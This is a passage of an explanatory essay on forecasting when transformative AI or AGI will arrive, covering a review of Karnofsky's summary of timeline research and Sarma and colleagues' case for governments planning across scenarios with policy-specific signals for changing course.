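They asked Karnofsky to define transformative AI more clearly, to say how much weight he gave each source, and to check whether he had missed research in Chinese. They also noted that six of his nine main sources came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's reviewers seemed credible to them, and the economists who reviewed the report on explosive growth mostly held university posts. But several reviewers of Cotra's report worked on AI safety or had funding to do so, which gives some support to the complaint that the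 discussion is insular.

The exchange had some of the features of peer review. Karnofsky added a note about an unreviewed report after seeing an earlier draft, and Grilo and Holm corrected two swapped figures after a reader found the error. But Grilo and Holm mainly tested whether Karnofsky's summary matched its sources. Less than six weeks after they published, Cotra moved her median about ten years earlier. Checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that her estimate would change, and there was no field to do the deeper checking.

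### Planning without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues think governments should stop waiting for agreement on when AGI will arrive. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Officials could plan for a rapid advance in AI in the same way, as one of several scenarios.

Some preparations make sense on nearly any timeline. Whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, governments will want staff who understand AI, the ability to test new systems, and regular contact with other governments. Other policies depend on when AGI arrives. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make most sense if powerful AI is close, while leaving workers and employers to adjust by themselves assumes it is far away. Sarma and colleagues want officials to say openly which assumption each policy depends on.

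They also argue that preparing too early has real downsides. Rules written for a danger that never comes could favour large companies over small ones and hold back useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. A government can't prepare fully for every scenario, so it still has to judge which ones are likely enough to spend money on. Planning across scenarios makes an exact date less important but still requires forecasting.

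Forecasters can also help by telling governments when to change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest a different signal for each kind of policy. Governments should adjust security measures as soon as a dangerous ability exists, even if no product uses it yet. They should keep supporting research whatever the timeline. Most help for workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, but governments need to start preparing it sooner, because legislatures and agencies take years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance.
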